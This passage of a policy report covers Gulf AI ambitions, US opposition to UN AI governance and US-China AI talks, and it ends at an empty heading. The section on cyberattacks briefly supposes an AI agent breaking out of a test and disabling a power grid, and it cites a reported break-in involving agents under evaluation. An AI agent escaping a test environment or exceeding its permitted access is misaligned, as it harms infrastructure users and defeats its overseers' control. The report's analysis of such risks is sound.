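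Alswaha said that the UN had declared the internet a necessity ten years earlier and that countries had then "failed collectively". He wanted them to declare AI an "existential necessity", which the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported as a call to make access to AI a human right. He did not explain why a second declaration would work better than the first. In Lesotho, some people walk long distances to charge a phone, and electricity would probably help them more than a declaration.

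Qatar's minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, wanted everyone to have access to computing power and open-source models, including in Arabic. He also asked for safe models under compatible rules and respect for human rights. Qatar already has a state-backed Arabic model, Fanar, trained on more than 300 billion words, according to *His Excellency the Prime Minister Unveils Fanar* from Qatar's Government Communications Office. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi have also launched Arabic models, according to Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*.

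Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, gave the most philosophical of the three speeches. He said that people call rulers merciful or tyrannical because of their decisions, and that AI now makes decisions too. To avoid tyranny, he proposed three safeguards from constitutional theory. Separation of power would give many people access to AI. Decentralisation would spread the infrastructure, and he said the UAE was investing in Africa and South America for this reason. An independent judiciary would have institutions like the UN shape AI's future and act as its "custodians".

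The third safeguard is the hardest to take literally, because neither the Dialogue nor the General Assembly can act as a judge. In June, Saudi Arabia addressed the General Assembly on behalf of the Arab Group, which includes the UAE. According to Alriyadh Daily, the Saudi ambassador wanted states to play a central role in AI governance and stressed each country's sovereign right to make its own policy. The safeguard is also hard to reconcile with that position, because a judge who had to respect every national policy would have little to rule on.

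These governments had worked on their role for at least a year:

- **Saudi Arabia:** Alswaha warned of an "existential gap" in access to AI at an ITU event in July 2025, according to Arab News' *Saudi communications minister urges decisive action, global cooperation to address AI divide* (2025).
- **UAE:** The head of its telecommunications regulator co-chaired ITU's own dialogue that same month. The UAE is also due to co-chair the next AI summit with Switzerland, according to Al-Ain's *Yapay zekâ etki zirvesi*.
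- **Qatar:** Hamad Bin Khalifa University held a conference on AI and moral traditions in September 2025 with two ministries and UNESCO, according to Skoltech's *AI Ethics conference held in Qatar by Hamad Bin Khalifa University* (2025).

### Are the figures right?

Alswaha said Saudi Arabia would reach 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity "over the next few years" and that the world would need more than 80. Capacity here means the electricity data centres can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Saudi Arabia, with about 0.4% of the world's people, would then have up to 7.5% of the capacity the world would need.

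Humain, an AI company that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025, plans to have 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030 and over 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). In early 2026, all Saudi data centres together had about 0.47 gigawatts.

Alswaha gave no date for the world's 80 gigawatts, and the figure looks low. *AI Data Centers ME*, by the consultancy BCG, puts the power demand of the world's data centres at 86 gigawatts in 2025 and 198 by 2030, with AI accounting for over half of the 2030 figure. Six gigawatts would be about 3% of the 2030 total, or at most 6% of the part for AI. Even these shares overstate Saudi Arabia's position, because they compare Saudi capacity in 2034 with world demand in 2030. Humain's target for 2030 is about 1% of that year's total.

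Al Olama said that "AI diffusion" in the UAE was 70%, the highest in the world this year. He presumably meant that 70% of working-age people there use AI, though he did not specify. The National (2026) confirmed that the UAE ranked first and attributed the ranking to Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, but did not give a percentage. Microsoft has a financial interest in the UAE's AI industry, having invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024. The figure also measures the use of AI rather than control over it.

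### Energy, money and American chips

AI developers want large sites with plenty of electricity, and in much of America and Europe they wait years for a grid connection. Gulf states have gas, sunshine, empty land and governments that can approve a project quickly. They also have money. The Saudi fund behind Humain is worth about $900 billion.

The largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building with American partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such site outside the United States. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

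The table compares the main plans with builders' progress by late 2026. It draws on Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

| Project | Planned capacity | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 MW | Two buildings for the first 200 MW finished; testing under way |
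| Humain campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1,500 MW | Work started on the first 100 MW |
| Humain's new deal with Nvidia | 84 MW | Announced in October; 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer |

Chips are the weak point. Humain's first 50-megawatt site was to have 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to EnterpriseAM. At that ratio, 6 gigawatts would take more than 2 million chips, though the real number would be lower because newer chips draw more power. Humain also has a $10 billion joint venture with AMD, another American chip designer, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* (2025). A second supplier helps with prices, but Nvidia and AMD must both follow American export rules.

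The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In Geneva, China's ambassador defined a sovereign country as one that need not take sides. By that definition, the UAE gave up some of its sovereignty in exchange for chips.

War has made the region's offer less attractive. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon had to move customers' work to other regions. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming the Abu Dhabi campus as a possible target. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. Most expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus, and officials were considering air defences and underground halls. G42 said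 work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

Money is also tighter in the Gulf than its reputation suggests. The Saudi fund wants its companies to rely on it less, so Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public and seeking $2.5 billion from outside investors. It signed another $667 million of financing deals in November, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia will need up to $42 billion by 2030, most of it debt, to build even half of the data centres that developers have announced.

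### Would poorer countries benefit?

If the Gulf states built everything they have planned, the American and Chinese share of compute would fall below 90%, and Alswaha's statistic would improve. But most of the countries he spoke for, such as Libya and Lesotho, would own no more compute than before.

The Abu Dhabi campus is far too large for the UAE alone. Five gigawatts is about 450 watts for each of the country's roughly 11 million residents, compared with around 50 watts of data centre capacity per person in the United States today. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Exports could help poorer countries if they lower prices or give customers a supplier that is easier to deal with. But buying from Abu Dhabi would not make customers independent of Washington, and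 G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that Hancock cited.

Saudi Arabia's investment terms also bring business into the country. Humain plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion, but will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or move staff there. "We don't do passive investments", its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said. The conditions are sensible industrial policy. A start-up in Nairobi would get useful capital, but would have to move part of its computing or workforce to the Gulf.

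The UAE's answer is decentralisation. Al Olama named no projects, but in 2024 G42 and Microsoft announced a $1 billion package for Kenya that included a geothermal-powered data centre. Such a site would cut delays for local users and give Kenya's government some leverage, but it would not spread ownership. Al Olama compared AI with the 80 ports he said the UAE manages worldwide. Port deals like these can go wrong for both sides. In 2018, Djibouti seized a container terminal from the Emirati company DP World, and the two spent years in court over it.

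According to Okaz, Alswaha said that Saudi Arabia connects East with West and North with South, and that it builds language models for the Arab and Islamic world. He also said that the Digital Cooperation Organization, which Saudi Arabia helped to found, would help give more than a billion people access to the best AI.

Money on terms that the recipients helped to set would be better evidence of solidarity. Humain's chief executive has put the cost of 6.6 gigawatts at about $77 billion, roughly 25 times the size of the Global Fund for AI that Guterres proposed. None of the three ministers mentioned the Fund in the plenary, according to the United Nations transcript. A Gulf state that contributed even 1% of Humain's planned spending would have been the Fund's first known donor.

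### Qatar's alliance

The initiative Al Mannai announced is the Global Alliance for AI Ethics. Hamad Bin Khalifa University launched and hosts it, according to Qatar News Agency's *Qatar Announces Launch of the Global Alliance for AI Ethics*. The university belongs to the Qatar Foundation. The interpreter called the alliance a "global coalition", which sounds like a group of governments.

The alliance's organisers argue that Western ideas dominate AI ethics and that other moral traditions get little attention. The alliance has an advisory board and two main projects, according to Qatar News Agency's *HBKU*. An observatory is to audit AI systems, score them on ethics and compare them. A heritage project is to digitise neglected archives and material in languages with little digital text, including Arabic. The UN's technology office supported a roundtable in Geneva where the board and other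 experts began work on a plan for cooperation.

The heritage project is the more promising of the two. Scanned archives would help any developer who lacks text in a small language and can access them. But old manuscripts lack modern terms, such as the word for "antibiotics", so the project would also need recent medical and technical texts.

An ethical score is harder to produce. The organisers want to include many moral traditions, but these disagree about blasphemy, privacy and the role of women, so to produce a single score the organisers would have to settle the disagreements or hide them. Separate scores with published criteria would be more honest. There appears to be no public record, as of early December, of any audit or score from the observatory or of any government joining the alliance. This does not show that the project has failed, since five months is not long for a university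 project.

Qatar presents the alliance as a way to stop a few countries or companies from monopolising the rules, according to Qatar News Agency's *GAAIE*. Mohammed Saeed Al Saqtri, a technology expert quoted by the agency, wanted countries to recognise each other's compliance checks, as they do in aviation. Costa Rica's minister had proposed much the same in the safety discussion.

### The human rights objections

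Al Olama's safeguards are an awkward subject for his own government. Critics ask why Gulf governments that share so little power with their own citizens should be trusted to share it with other countries. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar are also monarchies. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, rates all three "not free".

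Rights groups also cite specific cases. In 2016, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with spyware. It concluded that the UAE government was probably responsible. The authorities arrested Mansoor the next year, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for his online posts. In 2022, a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student, to 34 years for her activity on Twitter, though courts later reduced the sentence.

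Neither case needed advanced AI, but AI could make them more common. Without AI, police need people to read what citizens write, whereas with a good Arabic model they could search millions of posts for criticism, including posts in dialects that older software handled badly. The open Arabic models that Qatar asked for would be useful to censors as well as teachers.

Foreign customers also worry that a Gulf government could demand their data or shut a service down. American and Chinese hosting carries similar risks, but customers can challenge an American order in an independent court.

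The Gulf governments answer these objections only indirectly. Qatar made human rights and "meaningful human oversight" one of its three priorities. Mohammed Ghaly, who co-chairs the Qatari alliance, called the global debate on AI ethics a "Western-centric echo". He has a point about whose languages and traditions developers consider, but his criticism is a weak defence in cases like Mansoor's, because all three states have ratified the Arab Charter on Human Rights, which protects freedom of opinion and expression.

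Saudi Arabia's proposed right to AI does not answer the objection either, because it would help people who want to use AI but not people a government uses it on.

The UAE wants rules to focus on results. Al Olama called for a shift from regulation to the "governance of impact and outcomes", according to the state news agency's report in Aletihad, *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026). He also said that the UAE would bring AI agents into half of government operations within two years. That would test his approach on an unusually large scale, and the Panel found that no known method can guarantee that agents obey instructions. Even if results were good on average, a resident whose visa an agent wrongly cancelled would need an official or a court that could reverse the decision.

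## Why did the United States keep its distance?

The Trump administration believes governments should make AI rules at home. It thinks a UN process would slow the spread of AI and give China and Russia influence over American technology. It sent one adviser to speak in Geneva and has put far more effort into selling American AI abroad and into Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries.

### The American statement in Geneva

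Katie Strickland spoke for the United States on the afternoon of 7 July. The chair introduced her as a high-level representative, but Tanner and colleagues describe her as a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and say the United States took part "at the working level". According to the United Nations transcript, every other government speaker in that session was a minister or junior minister, except for a director-general who spoke for the EU.

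Strickland talked mostly about how to get more people to use AI. She said governments can help by using it well themselves and by giving people reasons to trust it. She called voluntary cooperation with companies the only approach to AI security that is "agile enough", because companies, unlike governments, know where the technology is heading. She did not mention the Panel, and she neither criticised the Dialogue nor promised to support it. Her microphone went off while she was inviting other countries to join the United States.

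Several of her sentences came almost word for word from a speech that her office's director, Michael Kratsios, had given at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February. She left out its best-known line, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026), and was politer than he had been, but the policy was the same.

### From sponsor to opponent

Two years earlier, the United States was leading the UN's work on AI. In March 2024 it proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI that more than 100 countries co-sponsored. Vice President Kamala Harris (2024) wrote in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, "Technology with global impact, such as AI, requires global action."

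Even then, American officials did not want the UN to be in charge. When Guterres's advisers argued for a central UN role that year, the United States responded with a less enthusiastic paper of its own, according to Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*. American doubts about the UN therefore predate Trump's second term, but in 2025 the United States began to reject the whole idea of global governance, including voluntary agreements.

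Kratsios announced the US position at the Security Council on 24 September 2025, the day before Guterres launched the Dialogue. According to CSIS, he rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called existential risk an "ideological fixation". No other country in that debate sided with the United States.

The United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's members. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States objected that the Panel overreached the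 UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

Eight days later, Kratsios criticised the Dialogue by name in New Delhi. He said that it and too many other forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", as AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Dialogue had not yet met, and his description turned out to be a poor one, because most governments there talked more about skills, money and infrastructure than about danger.

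The administration is willing to attend some international meetings on AI. Kratsios went to New Delhi with two under secretaries and an ambassador, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That was a much stronger delegation than a senior adviser, and India's summit had no permanent institution behind it.

### The case against a UN role

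The first American argument is about speed. Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks could have provided abundant energy if fear had not held it back. He said focusing on speculative risks protects large companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He wants each country to update its existing rules sector by sector. A health regulator, for example, would deal with AI that reads scans. Rules that had to suit both Germany and Lesotho would take years to negotiate, and AI would have changed by then.

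Many governments in Geneva would accept much of this argument. Indonesia, Kenya and Costa Rica all said they did not want uniform rules. But it is an argument against a global regulator, which nobody at the Dialogue had the power to create. It is a much weaker argument against a yearly meeting where governments compare what they have tried.

Kratsios also named lack of trust as one of the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States, and said policy frameworks are necessary to earn that trust. The same is presumably true abroad. A Kenyan regulator can't judge an American model without information from its developer and, acting alone, has little power to demand it. Strickland's point that companies know more than governments could equally support a duty to disclose.

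The second argument is that a UN process helps authoritarian states. According to CSIS, the administration wrote in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. Kratsios added that safety can become an excuse for "tyrannical control". This worry has some basis, given China's support among developing countries in the General Assembly and its group's language on "information security".

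Laura Caroli and Matt Mande of CSIS replied that American withdrawal leaves a vacuum that China appears ready to fill. The Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a goal, and one adviser with three minutes to speak can do little to advance it. The critics are probably right about the Dialogue, where the United States gave up an easy chance to shape the discussion. Their argument is weaker for China's new organisation in Shanghai, which China could have founded regardless of how many Americans came to Geneva.

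The third argument is that most countries would gain more from American technology than from a UN process. Kratsios said that no country can build every part of an AI system alone, so governments should buy the best components now while their own companies develop. Urvashi Aneja, who is not an ally of the White House, made a similar point in Geneva when she said that dependency was inevitable. By Kratsios's count, the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than 200 times the size of the fund Guterres proposed. Most of that money will not reach poor countries, but they might get access to the infrastructure it pays for.

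Buyers of American AI have to trust that their access will last. Cameron Kerry, who worked on the briefing by Tanner and colleagues, argued in a separate essay on 1 July that the administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models "scorches its hopes to export American AI". A government choosing an AI supplier for its hospitals would have good reason to ask whether a similar embargo could cut off its access.

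The administration still supports safety checks at home. On 2 June Trump signed an order letting developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release, Tanner and colleagues report. The arrangement is voluntary, and Trump explicitly ruled out compulsory licences. A separate federal centre has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models before release. These measures provide part of what Guterres asked for, but they lack common international standards and an outside body to check the results.

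### What Washington offers instead

The main offer is the American AI Exports Program, through which the United States promotes its whole "AI stack": chips, data centres, models and the software that runs on them. Kratsios said that developing countries face two extra barriers, a shortage of money and a shortage of technical skills. Ministers in Geneva named the same two. He announced several kinds of help:

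- **Loans and other finance:** Four American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, and a new World Bank fund have started AI programmes.
- **Skills:** The Tech Prosperity Corps, a new branch of the Peace Corps, will send volunteers to help partner countries use AI in public services.
- **Local companies:** A National Champions Initiative is meant to fit partner countries' own AI companies into the American stack.

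He gave no total for the money. The four agencies' help is for countries "as they import the American AI stack", so a ministry in Nairobi might get a loan for an American data centre but probably not for a Chinese or Kenyan one. This restriction is normal for export finance, but it makes the programme a poor substitute for the proposed Global Fund for AI, though the programme has lenders and the Fund has no known donors.

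Pax Silica is the second part of the offer. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten partners joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Five of the ten were Latin American (Panama, El Salvador, Costa Rica, Chile and Argentina), and the others were the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece and Kazakhstan. The first funding call is for a system that verifies where chips and minerals come from, so that trusted shipments can clear customs faster. Panama's ports will test it. The State Department expects to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, according to Tanner and colleagues.

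At the same summit, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which asks governments to treat AI primarily as an opportunity rather than as something to restrict. He criticised "digital sovereignty", meaning the belief that a country should control every layer of its technology. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, which he defined as the ability to "contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

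Even Brazil's ambassador, who defended digital sovereignty in Geneva, did not want to control every layer. Helberg's definition is also harder to meet than the one Kratsios gave in New Delhi, where he said that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology. A country like Lesotho could meet Kratsios's definition by buying that technology, but it would need a research industry to meet Helberg's.

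Sources give different numbers of supporters. On the first day of the summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau put the number at more than 20 countries. Tanner and colleagues count 35 signatories, including the United States, to what they call the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which appears to be the same text. More countries may have signed after Landau spoke.

### Chip controls

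The United States also controls who can buy its best chips, and has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Biden administration went further with a "diffusion framework" that sorted most of the world into tiers with different limits. Trump repealed the framework in 2025, and Kratsios told his hosts in New Delhi that it had put India in a second tier.

In the UN Security Council debate of September 2025, China's vice foreign minister condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS read as a clear reference to the controls.

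The administration sees exports and export controls as compatible, since both are meant to keep the world using American technology and keep China behind. Partner countries have more trouble reconciling the two. Kratsios promised them ownership of American-built infrastructure ("They build it; it's yours"), but data centre chips have to be replaced every few years, and a future administration could limit how many a partner country may buy, as Biden's did.

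### Countries that joined both

El Salvador joined Pax Silica at a summit less than two weeks before its ambassador, Egriselda López, co-chaired the Dialogue. At that summit, Landau said that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN, according to IANS.

Other new members were just as willing to work with the UN. Germany's minister told the Dialogue his country "warmly welcomes" it, and the Dutch minister said hers "strongly supports" it. Costa Rica helped lead the talks on the resolution that created the Dialogue. In Geneva, its minister asked governments to agree on minimum standards before the 2027 meeting, the kind of result American officials oppose. None of the nine countries that joined Pax Silica in June had voted against the Panel or abstained, although some may have missed the vote.

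Governments that take part in both Pax Silica and the Dialogue are being consistent, because Pax Silica deals with supply chains, the Dialogue deals with governance, and neither is binding. A small country can seek chips through Pax Silica and still want a say in AI governance at the UN. But taking part in both weakens the American claim that countries must choose between adopting AI and discussing it at the UN.

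### Has the position changed since July?

The administration's opposition to UN governance has not softened. At the UN in September, Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this position left the White House isolated, even compared with Xi Jinping.

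Kratsios was a little more open at the Security Council on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, he said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which implies that dialogue itself is acceptable. In June, a State Department official had similarly opposed global standards but seen value in coordination on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The clearest sign of a shift is a narrow agreement on AI incidents that the United States and China reached outside the UN.

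Some of the pressure to go further now comes from American companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight can catch up, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. At the UN on the day Kratsios spoke, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for global cooperation, according to ABC News (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI had proposed a US-led global coalition two days earlier. The White House may find such a coalition easier to accept than a UN process, because the United States would choose the partners and set the agenda.

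American opposition could matter more at the second Dialogue, in May 2027, because the co-chairs must seek "common understandings" among governments beforehand. They will have to decide how much weight to give the United States, which rejects the purpose of the exercise but is home to most of the companies it concerns.

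## How do American and Chinese experts still talk about AI security?

American and Chinese experts still talk through track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings of former officials, researchers and other specialists who cannot commit their governments to anything. One such dialogue, run by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, began in 2019. It continued through more than two years in which the two governments held no official (track I) talks on AI.

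### A conversation before the Dialogue

Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two American members of the group, discussed its work in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Hass directs the Brookings China centre, and Edelman runs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both used to work in government.

They spoke on the sidelines of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research's Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, not the Dialogue. The conference took place in Geneva on 18 and 19 June, according to UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026). That was more than two weeks before the Dialogue opened, but the two meetings are easy to confuse because Brookings published the podcast on 1 July.

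The conference covered military AI, which the General Assembly had kept out of the Dialogue. Microsoft co-sponsored the conference, and the organisers invited military officials, diplomats, companies and researchers, according to UNIDIR (2026). Edelman appeared on stage with Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which runs the Chinese side of the track II talks.

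### Why governments tolerate the talks

The group held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, about one every six months, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The members meet in neutral countries, though they met online during the pandemic. Two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the work, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

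Edelman says governments tolerate these talks mainly because they offer "total deniability". If an American official proposed that neither side use AI to choose targets near nuclear bases, Chinese officials might treat this as a formal offer or a sign of weakness, and the official's rivals in Washington might call it a concession. If a professor proposes the same thing, each government can see how the other side's experts react before adopting or disowning the idea.

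The unofficial talks also save work for officials, who Edelman said have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued in July that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They were defending official talks, but the point applies to unofficial ones too, and China presumably learns just as much.

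The results reach officials through publications, briefings and personal contacts. Brookings offered the group's findings to officials in April 2024, a month before the first government talks. Chinese experts also make their case in public. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January 2026 for official AI talks to resume. The two presidents agreed to resume them four months later. Nobody outside the governments can tell how much such appeals mattered.

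### What the experts worked on

The members found early on that they lacked shared definitions and could not be sure what the other side meant. They wrote parallel American and Chinese glossaries and published them in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the aim was to understand "why we define things differently" as well as to agree on definitions.

An agreement can fail because the two sides define a term differently. If two governments promise "human control" of a weapon, one may mean that a person approves every shot and the other that a person can switch the weapon off. Each could then keep the promise as it understood it and accuse the other of breaking it. Two parallel lists expose this kind of gap, which a single compromise text might hide. The group has now published three reports on terminology.

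The members also looked for limits on military use of AI. At a public event in January 2025, Brookings (2025) said the meetings were meant to find where the two teams agree and disagree on boundaries for AI in national security. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), by the Chinese organisers at Tsinghua CISS, reported "significant consensus" after nine rounds. One of its examples, which few people would dispute, was that the world should closely monitor AI's security risks, including its unpredictability. Members of both delegations also jointly wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson).

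Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, has proposed more detailed work on nuclear weapons. He wants experts to break weapon systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps and identify the risk at each one. A simplified version for a suspected missile attack could look like this:

1. **Detection:** Satellites and radar pick up a possible launch.
2. **Classification:** Software estimates whether it is a missile, a test or an error.
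3. **Assessment:** Officers compare the warning with other intelligence and prepare options.
4. **Decision:** A national leader decides whether to respond.

A rule that a person must take the last step would still allow AI in the other three steps. If the software wrongly classified a test as an attack, the leader would be in control but badly informed, perhaps with only minutes to decide. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, since AI might also reduce errors. He therefore wants both sides to agree on red lines, starting in track II talks.

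### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Hass said in June that the most pressing issue was AI's ability to strengthen cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Edelman added biological weapons, which Chinese experts had also raised. Both countries worry that terrorists or criminals will get hold of these capabilities.

Xiao Qian also described the danger that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke out of a test and disabled part of an American power grid, American officials would see an intrusion from China and might have only hours to decide whether anyone had ordered it. The Hugging Face break-in later that summer made this scenario more plausible, since it involved agents that OpenAI was only evaluating.

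The common ground on cyberattacks is narrower than it sounds, because both governments have their own hackers. American officials have accused China of targeting US defence and infrastructure, as DefenseScoop (2024) noted in an article on the group's meeting in Thailand. An agreement to keep hacking tools away from criminals would not restrain either government's own hacking.

The two governments' interests are closer on biological weapons, since neither would gain if a terrorist obtained a dangerous pathogen. But useful talks might require each side to reveal what its best models can do and which of its safeguards fail. Edelman called it "a pretty tall order" for Trump and Xi to discuss something so sensitive.

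### The official record

Official talks have progressed intermittently. The table starts with the summit described in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (Sun and Liu, 2024). Its later entries draw on Chinese and American accounts.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | San Francisco | Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials held the first talks |
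| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to hold official AI talks |
| September 2026 | New York | Officials discussed AI during trade negotiations |
| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agreed on regular AI talks and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary |

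*More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) reports that the United States and China agreed in Geneva in 2024 to discuss their concerns and share their domestic approaches to AI risk. Sun later wrote that the meeting had made AI a "standing item" in official talks, but that is hard to accept because no second meeting followed for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, by his colleague Xiao (2026), calls the gap remarkable.

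Hass called the 2024 meeting "shambolic". He said the diplomats had not prepared it properly, so the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the results. He advised settling both before the next talks.

The governments only partly followed that advice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, as Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry said this was the first discussion of AI under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using a channel that already worked was quick, but trade officials are not the obvious people to discuss pathogens or nuclear warning systems, and a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt safety talks.

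The two governments used different names for the subject of their new talks. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's State Council still wrote "AI", as the two statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the White House's term could cause confusion about which systems the talks cover.

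### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical result so far and closely resembles what Xiao had recommended in her essay for CISS. Bessent said in November that each side would use it to alert the other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

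A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The alert threshold matters most, because the other side will soon ignore the messages if officials must report every misbehaving agent, and a warning may come too late if they report only disasters. Track II experts could help by drafting a list of reportable incidents, since they have practice defining terms and neither government would have to defend the first version.

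The two militaries may get their own channel. China's foreign ministry said in September that both sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The Washington statements scheduled the next AI talks for November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether a separate session on AI took place. Afterwards, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also said the agreement covered only "major" military operations. That is a much narrower commitment, because a drone strike on a single vehicle is a military decision but probably not a major operation.

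Xi spoke in more general terms. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he wanted AI always to remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is only formally "involved" in each decision.

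### Why the talks survive rivalry

Edelman said the talks rest on "mutual interest" instead of trust, and compared them with American and Soviet talks during the Cold War. He was struck to hear Chinese experts say that AI was moving faster than their government could follow, a complaint he had heard in Washington for years. Hass added that progress is "jagged". Several meetings may seem pointless before one achieves a lot, so a bad round is not a good reason to stop.

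Events in November support the view that rivalry need not end the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent also said that American companies needed to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. The leaders still discussed AI safety. A crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test for the talks.

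### Are the results worth much?

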